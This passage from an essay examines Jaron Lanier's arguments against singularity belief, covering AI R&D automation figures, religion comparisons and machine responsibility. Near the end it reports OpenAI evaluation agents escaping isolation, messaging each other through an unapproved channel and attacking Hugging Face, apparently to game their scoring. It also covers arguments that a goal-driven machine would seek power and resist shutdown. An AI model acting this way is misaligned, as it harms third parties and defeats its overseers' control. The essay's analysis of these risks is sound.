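The most direct evidence comes from AI companies. Anthropic reported that its systems led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary on the website of the research organisation GovAI, defines "led" as completing the work with only high-level supervision and gives the figure for five months earlier as 1 per cent. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models had rated the work, and no outsider has checked the result.

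Even if the figure is accurate, it does not measure the speed of progress. Suppose the systems took over 26 per cent of the work and finished it instantly, while people did the rest at their old pace. Research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if the systems mostly do extra tasks that nobody would have done otherwise. Anthropic also said in September that it had found no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI. That is compatible with the figure, but it does not rule out a smaller speedup, such as 50 per cent.

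OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026). Cunningham and colleagues cite another OpenAI figure, that the share of its research computing used to run coding models rose a hundredfold in six months. This is good evidence that its researchers find the models useful, but it measures computing use rather than discoveries.

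They also report that Anthropic compared models' decisions about what to try next in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, while models released in 2025 had only matched the researchers. This matters because critics often expect judgement, or research "taste", to be the last thing people contribute. However, choosing a good next step is easier than planning a research programme that takes a year to produce results. The leading models can beat people given 8 to 40 hours on well-defined optimisation problems, but they still do badly on complicated debugging.

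Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. The paper treats an explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. This doesn't require anything to become infinite, so it could happen even if an explosion in Cunningham's sense never does. According to the GovAI summary, only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI. Automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because companies can run many copies of an AI system at the same time.

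Adding researchers would not help much if they had to wait for the same computers to run their experiments. According to the summary, preliminary evidence suggests that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. But the authors also accept that limited hardware, diminishing returns or the difficulty of full automation could slow an explosion or prevent it, according to the Greek news site InfoCom in *Researchers call for state control before a possible "intelligence explosion"* (2026). Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity, but much of the evidence comes from their employers.

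Forecasts differ accordingly. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that by 2029 effective computing, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave an 8 per cent chance. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gave at least a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human involvement. These forecasts concern different events, since a machine could build a successor that is only slightly better. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled its November 2026 update *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, according to the references in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

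Better data may not lead forecasters to agree. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus on whether AI progress would accelerate or level off if AI did more of the research. People start from different assumptions about how research works, so they can interpret the same figures differently. If machines come to do 90 per cent of AI research, for example, one person may expect them to do the rest soon, while another may conclude that the hard part remains.

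## Whether belief in the singularity is religious

Lanier thought that people who predicted a singularity had rebuilt a religion while believing they had left religion behind. He made the comparison throughout his manifesto, usually calling the prediction an "eschatology", a term from theology. He joked that his colleagues needed a god to make their computers clever and had chosen Charles Darwin, who even had a beard.

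### Lanier's charge

In 2000 Lanier accused his opponents of "a doctrine of historical predestination", the belief that history is heading for a fixed end whatever anyone does. He thought they shared this belief with some of history's worst ideologies, chiefly Marxism. Marx had expected capitalism to collapse and a classless society to follow. But Lanier considered Marxism's "greatest crime" to be its claim to be the only complete way to understand life, which he thought worse than any of its false claims. He feared that his opponents' ideas might become as influential as those of Marx or Freud, or more so, because programmers could build them into the software that runs people's lives.

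He also compared arguments that a computer could be conscious to proofs of God's existence. In both cases, people try to establish by reasoning something that no instrument can detect. The comparison is fair, but it concerns consciousness, and machines could overtake people without being conscious.

Lanier returned to the subject in "The First Church of Robotics", an opinion piece in the *New York Times* of 9 August 2010. Litwin Books' *Jaron Lanier Op-Ed on AI* describes it as a brief return to ideas from *You Are Not a Gadget*, published the same year. Lanier concluded that "what we are seeing is a new religion, expressed through an engineering culture", as quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Jaron Lanier Wants to Secularize AI* (2014). He advised engineers to keep their religious ideas out of their work.

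In the book, Lanier explains how this could happen to people who reject religion. *It's like poetry, they rhyme* quotes a passage in which he recalls that Marxists and Freudians both claimed to be scientific and saw themselves as enemies of religious fantasy, yet "both invented their own fantasies that were just as weird". He thought the singularity was another such fantasy, with its own end of the world and momentous events that only initiates could appreciate. He had in mind well-meaning Marxists before Stalin and Mao, so he did not mean this as an insult.

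Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, compared the superintelligent machine to a god that people regard with "terrified awe" and may hope to influence. He thought people who dreaded such a machine, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, were reacting to the same myth as those who welcomed it. He also thought the myth served a priesthood. In his view, people who built a pyramid for a god were working for an elite, and he saw a similar arrangement in translation software, whose owners profit from examples that human translators supply without pay. The myth could serve an elite whether or not superintelligence is coming. Lanier stressed that he did not object to the algorithms, or to the many religious people he liked.

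### Origins, needs and evidence

Calling a belief religious can mean that it descends from religious ideas, that it meets the same needs as religion, or that people hold it without adequate evidence. Lanier's comparisons involve all three. Only the third is a reason to doubt the prediction of a singularity, though a belief held without adequate evidence can still be true.

The history of cosmology shows that a religious origin does not make an idea false. Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed in 1931 that the universe had expanded from a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of the Book of Genesis. But in 1965 radio astronomers reported radiation left over from the early universe, and most physicists came to accept the theory, now called the big bang.

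People's motives matter a little more. If many engineers expect to live for ever because they badly want to, the number of believers is poor evidence that they are right. But their motives don't affect how good their arguments are.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion whose work on the subject is the most detailed, is interested in the predictions' influence and says that his analysis matters whether or not they are accurate. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he points out that a 2007 report by a US congressional committee cited Kurzweil and discussed the singularity. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on the first graduate programme at Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found in California.

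### Where the ideas came from

The Frailest Thing argues that what Lanier described as a new religion is much older than he imagined. The historian David Noble had traced what he called the religion of technology back to the Middle Ages, when some Christian thinkers hoped that the practical arts would help people recover the perfection Adam had lost.

In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three features of early Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the expectation that people will receive purified bodies to live in it. He found close parallels in popular science, chiefly in two books by Hans Moravec and two by Kurzweil.

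| | Ancient apocalyptic beliefs | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil forces make good people suffer | Bodies limit what people can learn, and then they die |
| The world to come | A kingdom that God has purified of evil | A virtual world full of superintelligent minds |
| What people become | Immortal beings with angelic bodies | Immortal programs |
| What happens to the dead | God raises them | Computers recreate them |
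| Why it will happen | God has planned it | Evolution and technology keep accelerating |

Some of these parallels are looser than others. In the Book of Revelation, a last judgement separates the righteous from the wicked, but Kurzweil's forecasts include no such judgement. As the philosopher Diane Proudfoot noted in her chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, Moravec wrote that "superintelligence is not perfection", so the future he described was not quite heaven. The engineer Kevin Warwick, whom Geraci also discusses, expected people to add computers to their brains rather than leave their bodies behind.

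The transhumanist Giulio Prisco (2010), in *Book Review*, thought Geraci made too much of a supposed hatred of the body. Prisco regards bodies and brains as good machines and hopes engineers will build better ones. He would still like to replace his body eventually, so he disputes the contempt in Geraci's comparison but not the hope of a new body.

Even if belief in the singularity closely resembles religious belief, that does not prove that one came from the other. People everywhere fear death, and they could imagine similar ways of escaping it without influencing one another. Geraci's best evidence for religious influence is a contrast with Japan. Shinto allows for a sacred power in man-made objects as well as in trees and rivers, and in the early days of industrial robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories installed them. Geraci thinks such traditions helped the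 Japanese welcome robots into public life, while Western writers dreamed of escaping into machines.

This contrast fits his theory, but Japan and the United States differ in much besides religion. Geraci also concedes that nobody could have predicted from ancient Christianity that people would want to upload their minds. He still claims a Christian origin, however. *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, an extract from his later book on India and the United States, says that the salvation science promises "has its roots in Christian theology".

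The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres proposed a different origin for belief in the singularity in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements range from efforts to improve the human body to the view that the far future should weigh heavily in our decisions now. Gebru and Torres group them together and trace them to twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They argue that the hope of utopia these movements share drives the race to build artificial general intelligence.

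In a reply for *Asterisk* magazine, *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), Ozy Brennan objected that the term lumps together people with very different views. Yudkowsky, for example, wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligent machines, while others grouped under the term want those machines as soon as possible. Lanier's list of six beliefs had the same weakness. In any case, a forecast can be right even if it grew out of shameful or religious ideas.

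### What the belief does for people

For his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci interviewed roboticists and AI researchers and spent time with users of Second Life, an online virtual world where he attended transhumanist meetings between 2007 and 2009. According to Prisco, he also saw the founding of the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that wanted to create a new religion based on science.

Some advocates accept the religious label. When Prisco joined the extropians' mailing list in the late 1990s, he thought he had found "a powerful new religion", but he did not say so because he expected the members to throw him out. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, filed papers with the American tax authorities to register a church called Way of the Future. Greg Epstein writes in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* that the church's purpose included the worship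 of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence".

These examples show that the singularity can meet religious needs, but not that it does so for most people who expect it. When Geraci visited the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. He also surveyed enthusiasts on a robotics website and found that 30 per cent had read at least one of the books. But those readers may not have believed what they read, and the people who answered the survey may not have been typical.

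Geraci calls transhumanism a religion partly because he uses a very broad definition. He borrows it from the historian David Chidester, who defines religion as negotiating what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. By this definition, Lanier's manifesto is religious too, since he spends much of it explaining how people differ from machines.

Lincoln Cannon (2011) writes in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* that the singularity is not itself a religion but is compatible with religious views. A Christian, for example, could expect superintelligent machines as a factual matter and still worship God rather than the machines.

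People who fear AI can also find religious meaning in it. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) extends Geraci's comparison from Moravec and Kurzweil to their present-day successors, including people who expect AI to bring disaster. If both the hope and the fear are religious, calling them religious doesn't help anyone decide which is justified.

### Whether the evidence is adequate

Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord, in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2011), described believers in the singularity as fideists, people who rely on faith without support from reason or observation. They added that even Descartes, Pascal and Leibniz, who all believed in God, thought little of fideism. They repeated the argument with Paul Bello in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012).

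Their conclusion was too strong even then. Chalmers had published his argument for an intelligence explosion in 2010, giving reasons for each premise. The premises may be false, but people who accept them for those reasons are not relying on faith alone. Critics can dispute such an argument without discussing religion, as Thorstad does when he argues that good ideas become harder to find.

Lanier made an objection of this kind in *The Myth of AI*. He had heard people argue that scientists would soon understand the brain because knowledge of it was growing exponentially. He answered that a traveller who is speeding up cannot know she will arrive soon unless she knows how far she has to go. This is a good objection to any forecast that relies on acceleration alone, and it does not depend on comparing the singularity to a religion.

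Kurzweil denied in 2001 that "any particular story is inevitable", but he still expected evolution to continue at an exponential pace. He therefore treated the speed of change as more or less settled and left its consequences open, so Lanier's charge of predestination is only partly fair to him. In the same reply, Kurzweil said that evolution moves in a "spiritual direction", because it leads to more intelligence, creativity, beauty and love, qualities that people have described God as having without limit. This language is openly religious, but his predicted dates do not depend on it.

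Some advocates answer that resembling a religion does not make their forecasts wrong, and that these forecasts, unlike articles of faith, have dates and can fail. The first point is right, but religious prophets have given dates too. William Miller, an American farmer and preacher, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would soon return, and his followers settled on 22 October 1844. When the day passed, many of them gave up the belief. Others decided that the date was correct but that the event had taken place in heaven.

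Predicting a date for the singularity is useful only if people will admit when the forecast has failed. The philosopher Karl Popper had criticised Marxists and Freudians on this point long before Lanier compared them to singularity advocates. Popper thought that some of Marx's predictions were testable and had failed, and that his followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. He complained that Freud's theories could explain any behaviour, so no observation could count against them. Lanier's comparison is justified to the extent that singularity advocates also protect their forecasts from being refuted.

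### Applying the charge to Kurzweil and Lanier

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil acknowledged a superficial similarity between the singularity and what traditional religions promise. But he denied looking for a substitute for religion and said he began studying trends to time his inventions. He may have absorbed religious ideas without noticing, but his charts of computer prices do not depend on them.

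Kurzweil's belief in the singularity seems to meet a need that religion has often met. His father, a musician, died when Kurzweil was 22. Kurzweil has kept his father's papers and has spoken of using them one day to create a computer version of him. That hope might make him too ready to believe that the necessary technology will arrive in time, but this would not show that his forecast is wrong.

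Some of Kurzweil's beliefs are easier to test than others. In 2010 he graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and judged 86 per cent of them correct or essentially correct. A forecaster who grades his own predictions can easily reinterpret a failure, which is what Popper objected to. Other people, however, will judge Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor on the Turing test. No such panel could decide whether a program that talked like his father really was his father. The question in the title of Proudfoot's chapter, *Software Immortals: Science or Faith?*, is harder to answer for this belief than for the bet.

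Lanier's own views can look religious too. He describes experience as separate from everything science can study, which resembles the traditional idea of a soul. His belief in the special importance of people gives his work a purpose, since he wants engineers to design tools around human beings. He also admitted that he left computers outside his circle of empathy partly on faith.

In their 2008 conversation, Yudkowsky turned Lanier's charge of religion against him, saying that it is religious to declare consciousness beyond explanation. Lanier spoke of the "Hard AI religion". Both men meant a belief that its holder protects from evidence, and both were talking about consciousness, not about whether machines will overtake people.

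Lanier's claims about software did not rest on faith. His failed forecast about the size of programs was at least as easy to test as any of Kurzweil's predictions.

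## Whether machines or people are responsible

Lanier closed his manifesto by rejecting the excuse that history is heading for a fixed end, so nobody in particular is to blame for what happens on the way. He wrote that "whatever happens will be the responsibility of individual people who do specific things", and added, "There is no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility." A machine is autonomous to the extent that it chooses its steps without a person directing each one. Lanier was claiming that people who call a machine autonomous are describing their own failure to take charge.

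### Fact, morality and consequences

Lanier's conclusion supports three readings, and different evidence bears on each.

| Kind of claim | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | People always control what machines do | A machine does harm that nobody chose and nobody could stop in time |
| Moral | People always have to answer for what machines do | A case in which it would be unjust to make anyone answer |
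| About consequences | Believing in autonomous machines makes people careless | Evidence that believers supervise machines at least as closely as sceptics do |

Lanier defended the factual claim by imagining nanobots, robots the size of molecules. He thought they would either run old software such as Linux, evolve as slowly as natural organisms, or do new things soon but depend on people. In each case, he concluded, "humans will be in control, for better or for worse".

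Lanier left out nanobots that do new things without depending on people, because he thought nobody could write the software for them. His factual claim therefore depends on his claims about software. Even the cases he included don't all support it. Bacteria evolve by natural selection, and people have never controlled them. Old software can escape control too. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a small program that copied itself from computer to computer across the internet. It spread much faster than he expected and disabled thousands of machines, and he could not stop it. A jury convicted him in 1990.

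The factual claim is interesting only if control includes being able to stop or redirect the machine. Morris did control the program in a weaker sense, since he wrote and released it, but in that sense parents also control everything their grown-up children do.

The Morris case also shows that the moral claim can hold even if the factual one is false. The philosopher Andreas Matthias challenged the moral claim in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that when a machine learns from experience, its makers may be unable to predict or control what it does, so blaming them would be unjust, and there may be nobody else to blame. But people can be answerable for things they cannot control. In English law, someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries it causes even if he took every care, because he chose to keep one. The same reasoning could apply to a company that releases an unpredictable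 machine. This defends the moral claim as a rule about who has to put things right, but doesn't show that somebody is always at fault.

Lanier's claim about consequences rests on his remark that treating technology as autonomous is "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy". People who think a machine can run itself stop watching it, and then nobody is in charge. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly, and that the car's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

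This is the carelessness Lanier warned about, but it also shows a danger in his moral rule. If a person must always be held responsible for what a machine does, the blame may fall on whoever was sitting nearest to it.

### The very rich and everyone else

In 2000 Lanier was less afraid of machines than of what rich people would do with them. He thought the internet had made the economy almost free of friction, so that people could make a fortune in months instead of decades. Since they lived at least as long as before, anyone good at getting rich could get far richer in a lifetime. Everyone's income might rise, but the gap would widen if the highest incomes rose fastest. Suppose one person earns ten times as much as another, and the richer person's income grows by 7 per cent a year while the poorer person's grows by 2 per cent. After thirty years the poorer person's income has risen by 81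 per cent, but the richer person earns 42 times as much as the poorer one.

Bad software would keep longer lives and cleverer children expensive, so people with wealth on that scale could become the separate species Lanier feared. He found this ironic, because the tools that would make near-immortality cheap would also make Joy's engineered epidemics cheap. Bad software would therefore protect humanity from the epidemics but reserve the benefits for a few.

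Kurzweil answered that unequal access was nothing new, and that prices fall so fast that these technologies soon become "almost free". His example was the information available on the web, which in 2001 reached only a small part of the world. He was right about the web, which about three quarters of the world's people now use. The price of reading a human genome has also fallen, from roughly $100 million in 2001 to less than $1,000, but changing one is still expensive. Casgevy, a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease that American regulators approved in December 2023, had a list price of $2.2 million per patient. That price may fall, but so far the pattern fits Lanier's expectation that altering living things safely would remain difficult.

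Free products can also make their owners extremely rich. StarTalk's *Fixing the Internet with Jaron Lanier* describes Lanier's argument that digital networks concentrate wealth and power through the network effect. Each new user makes a network more useful to the others, so the largest network tends to attract everyone. A free search engine therefore supports both Kurzweil's point about who can use a technology and Lanier's point about who profits from it.

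There is also some evidence of a biological gap. Raj Chetty and colleagues studied tax and death records for *The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy in the United States* (2016). Between 2001 and 2014, life expectancy rose by 2.3 years for men in the richest 5 per cent, but by only 0.3 years for men in the poorest 5 per cent. This inequality is serious, but it is nothing like a division into species. It also separates the rich from the poor, whereas Lanier expected the worst split to come between "the ultra-rich and the merely better off".

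### Killer drones

Lanier returned to the question of control in *The Myth of AI* (2014), where he imagined a cheap drone that anyone could make on a 3D printer and send to kill somebody. In one version, teenagers or terrorists send out swarms of these drones, and in the other, an AI system does. Lanier thought the problem was the same in both, because the harm comes from the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world. He argued that society has to stop killer drones from spreading, regardless of who or what directs them, and he accused technologists of worrying about AI to avoid that political problem.

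In *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied on behalf of people who feared superintelligent machines. It compared Lanier's argument to saying that humans rule the planet because of their actuators, not their intelligence.

The comparison is good, but Lanier's advice is still useful because even a brilliant planner needs some way to act. He was wrong to treat the planner as unimportant. Police can arrest teenagers, and the threat of prison may deter them. If a government manages to ban the drones, a clever attacker will look for something else to use, and is more likely to find it the cleverer it is. Lanier also relied on the state of AI when he was writing, saying that "for the time being" nobody had an AI algorithm good enough to run such an attack.

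### Goals without malice

MIRI complained mainly that critics kept arguing against a fear it did not have. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for example, had asked why an intelligent robot would want to depose its masters. MIRI agreed that intelligence doesn't bring a lust for power, but argued that power is useful for almost any goal. A machine whose only goal was to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would do better with more computers, and better still if nobody could switch it off. It could harm people without having any feelings about them because, as Yudkowsky put it, "you are made of atoms it can use for something else".

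Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, made a related point in his reply on Edge. When engineers give a system an objective, they may leave out something they care about. The system can then push whatever they left out to an extreme if this helps it meet the objective even slightly. Suppose a company tells a program to deliver parcels as quickly as possible and forgets to mention the drivers' need for sleep. The program may follow that instruction by scheduling twenty-hour shifts, which the company never wanted.

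None of this requires the program to be a person, be conscious, or belong inside anyone's circle of empathy. Lanier often attacked the belief that machines are autonomous by attacking the belief that they are creatures, but Russell and MIRI had separated those beliefs. A chess program takes its opponent's queen without caring about anything, and its programmer may be unable to stop it from winning.

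The argument is weaker when it moves from machines conflicting with people to machines taking over the world. A delivery program may well give a worker a terrible shift, but to take over the world it would have to pursue its goal without limit, plan far ahead and overcome everyone who resisted. MIRI referred readers to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for answers to such objections. But a system can get out of control without being able to do any of this, which is enough to refute Lanier's factual claim.

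Kevin Kelly had written in the same discussion that, as far as he could tell, AIs had not yet made a decision that their creators regretted. MIRI answered with the example of Knight Capital, an American trading firm. On 1 August 2012, the firm's software sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, so the case is a good example of lost control, though a poor one of artificial intelligence. The regulator fined the firm $12 million.

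### AI as a collaboration

Lanier's alternative to the idea of an autonomous machine began with translation software. According to *The Myth of AI*, researchers spent three decades trying and failing to write a compact program that could translate with the help of two dictionaries. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere succeeded by matching new sentences with phrases from a huge collection of human translations. Slang and the news keep changing, so translation services need fresh examples every day. Because the software still depends on translators' unpaid work, Lanier objected to comparing them to buggy-whip makers, whose trade disappeared with the horse-drawn carriage.

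Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl widened the argument in *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology* (*Wired*, March 2020). They described AI as the belief that a small technical elite can and should build systems that become independent of most people and eventually replace them. They offered Taiwan as an alternative, where citizens had used software to deliberate together. The title overstates the case, because AI can be both. A program that translates Japanese, for example, works whether or not its makers want to replace anyone.

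In 2023 Lanier applied the idea to chatbots in *There Is No A.I.*, an essay for *The New Yorker*. That May he told UnHerd that the new systems were "a giant mash-up of human expression" and a form of social collaboration. He recommended this description because it gives people more to do, but he did not claim to have proved it true and the alternative false. For example, if a chatbot starts to talk like a jealous lover, its makers could trace the behaviour to its human sources and discover that it was imitating a soap opera. He had refused to sign an open letter calling for a pause in AI development because he thought it treated AI as an alien being, which nobody knows how to regulate.

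Lanier compared AI to the Boeing 737 Max, an airliner with an automatic system that could push the plane's nose down. Two crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Lanier blamed the circumstances surrounding the system, including how Boeing sold it, what the company withheld and how it trained pilots. He thought AI would likewise become dangerous mainly through how people present and use it.

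Lanier's comparison to Boeing supports his moral claim, since people there made all the decisions. But the system was also badly designed, because it relied on a single sensor and kept pushing the plane's nose down when that sensor gave false readings. The pilots knew something was wrong and fought the system until they crashed. Lanier's example therefore counts against the idea that people always control machines.

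Lanier went further in a *Guardian* interview, reprinted in TyN Magazine as *Tech guru Jaron Lanier*, where he said that the idea of AI surpassing human ability is silly "because it's made of human abilities". A car goes faster than a runner, he said, but nobody says it has become a better runner. The comparison is of limited help, because a car can injure people without being a runner. Something made of human abilities can also exceed them. A language model learns from what people have written, but OpenAI's has produced proofs that no person had found. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, didn't even learn from human examples. It started from the rules of chess and became better than any person by playing against itself.

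Lanier has kept to the same theme in 2026. At Brown University in April, he complained about the habit of saying "The AI did this; the AI did that" (Brown University, *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI*, 2026). A month later he appeared on StarTalk, a podcast presented by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. Pangambam (2026), in *StarTalk*, transcribes the conversation under the title *There Is No AI Really (It's Just People)*. Lanier says there that his agreement with Microsoft lets him criticise the company as long as he makes clear that he isn't speaking for it.

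In November the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒 reported in *傑倫·拉尼爾警告：矽谷AI恐陷成癮危機 重蹈社群媒體舊路* (2026) that Lanier had questioned treating chatbots as a new species. He also doubted that AI would bring the abundance its makers promise, and warned that companies might make chatbots addictive, as they had done with social media. The article summarises foreign coverage without naming the original interview, so it is more reliable for his opinions than for his exact wording.

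### Paying for data

Lanier's practical proposal, which he calls "data dignity", is that when an AI system produces something valuable, the people whose work contributed most to it would receive credit and money. In a 2026 podcast introduced by Existential Hope's *The best AI future nobody is talking about*, he presented this as a better response to automation than a universal basic income, which he considers unstable. He asked what would happen if AI created "new classes of creative people instead of new classes of obsolete people".

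Lanier argued in *The Myth of AI* that free services are not enough payment. A musician who lives on informal benefits has to play every night, and she earns nothing if she or her child falls ill. In his view, wages, savings and property exist because people are fragile, and free translation software does not help anyone save for old age.

To pay contributors, a company would have to identify them. It could in principle remove one document from the training data, retrain the model and see how much its answer changes. Nobody could afford to do this for billions of documents, so researchers estimate the effect mathematically. Existential Hope recommends Anthropic's work on such methods. These methods are much better at finding documents that resemble an answer than at dividing the credit precisely, because most answers draw a little on an enormous number of sources.

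That also affects how much anyone would earn. Suppose an AI company sets aside $10 billion a year. If a billion contributors share it equally, each gets $10. If half the money instead goes to the million people whose work mattered most, they get $5,000 each and everyone else gets about $5. The scheme could provide useful extra income for some writers, programmers and translators, but at that scale it could not replace most people's wages.

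Companies can pay when they have to. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. However, the payment was for books that it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the case did not establish a right to the regular income that Lanier wants.

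### The attack on Hugging Face

Lanier has stated his view of responsibility more carefully in recent years. In 2000 he denied that there was any difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility. In a podcast debate with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in January 2026, he was willing to suppose that a machine might be autonomous, but he still held people responsible for it. He said, "I don't care how autonomous your AI is", and insisted that "some human has to be responsible for what it does", as quoted in SoylentNews' *'Society cannot function if no one is accountable for AI'*.

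Six months later, an incident at OpenAI tested both versions. The company was evaluating how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. Between 11 and 13 July, some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the evaluation would score them.

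Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its own agents were the likely attackers, and then moved to contain them. People could not have stopped or redirected the attack while they did not know what was happening, so Lanier's factual claim is false in any sense that matters. The incident also fits Russell's warning fairly well. The agents pursued a scored task in a way their makers did not want, and they did not need to hate Hugging Face or be conscious to do so.

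Lanier could reply that people at OpenAI built the agents, gave them their tools and failed to isolate them, so what looks like autonomy was carelessness. Carelessness may well have been part of the cause, but it is different from autonomy. Two companies could neglect their safeguards in exactly the same way, yet one company's agents might stay within their task while the other's break into somebody else's computers. Both companies would have given up the same amount of responsibility, but only the second would have a problem with what its agents decided to do.

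The idea of AI as a collaboration is not much help here either. The agents presumably learned their skills from text and code written by people who did not know about the attack and could not have prevented it. Those people might deserve credit or payment for their work, but OpenAI is responsible for how it used that work.

OpenAI largely behaved as if it accepted that. It published a technical report on the incident in August and paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) that US senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the company in September. Nobody proposed to punish the agents. The incident is therefore consistent with the moral claim, but it can't prove that claim, which is about who ought to be held responsible.

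However, Lanier spoke of "individual people" and "some human", while here a company was held responsible. Holding a company responsible makes it less likely that one junior engineer will take the blame, as Uber's safety driver did. It also makes it easier for the people who made the important decisions to avoid personal responsibility.

It is also unclear whether a belief in autonomous machines made OpenAI careless. The opposite mistake would have been just as dangerous, since engineers who are sure that software only does what people tell it to do have little reason to watch for an escape. Researchers could study this by telling one group of engineers that the agents they supervise are tools, telling another group that the same agents may act on their own, and counting the unauthorised actions each group catches.
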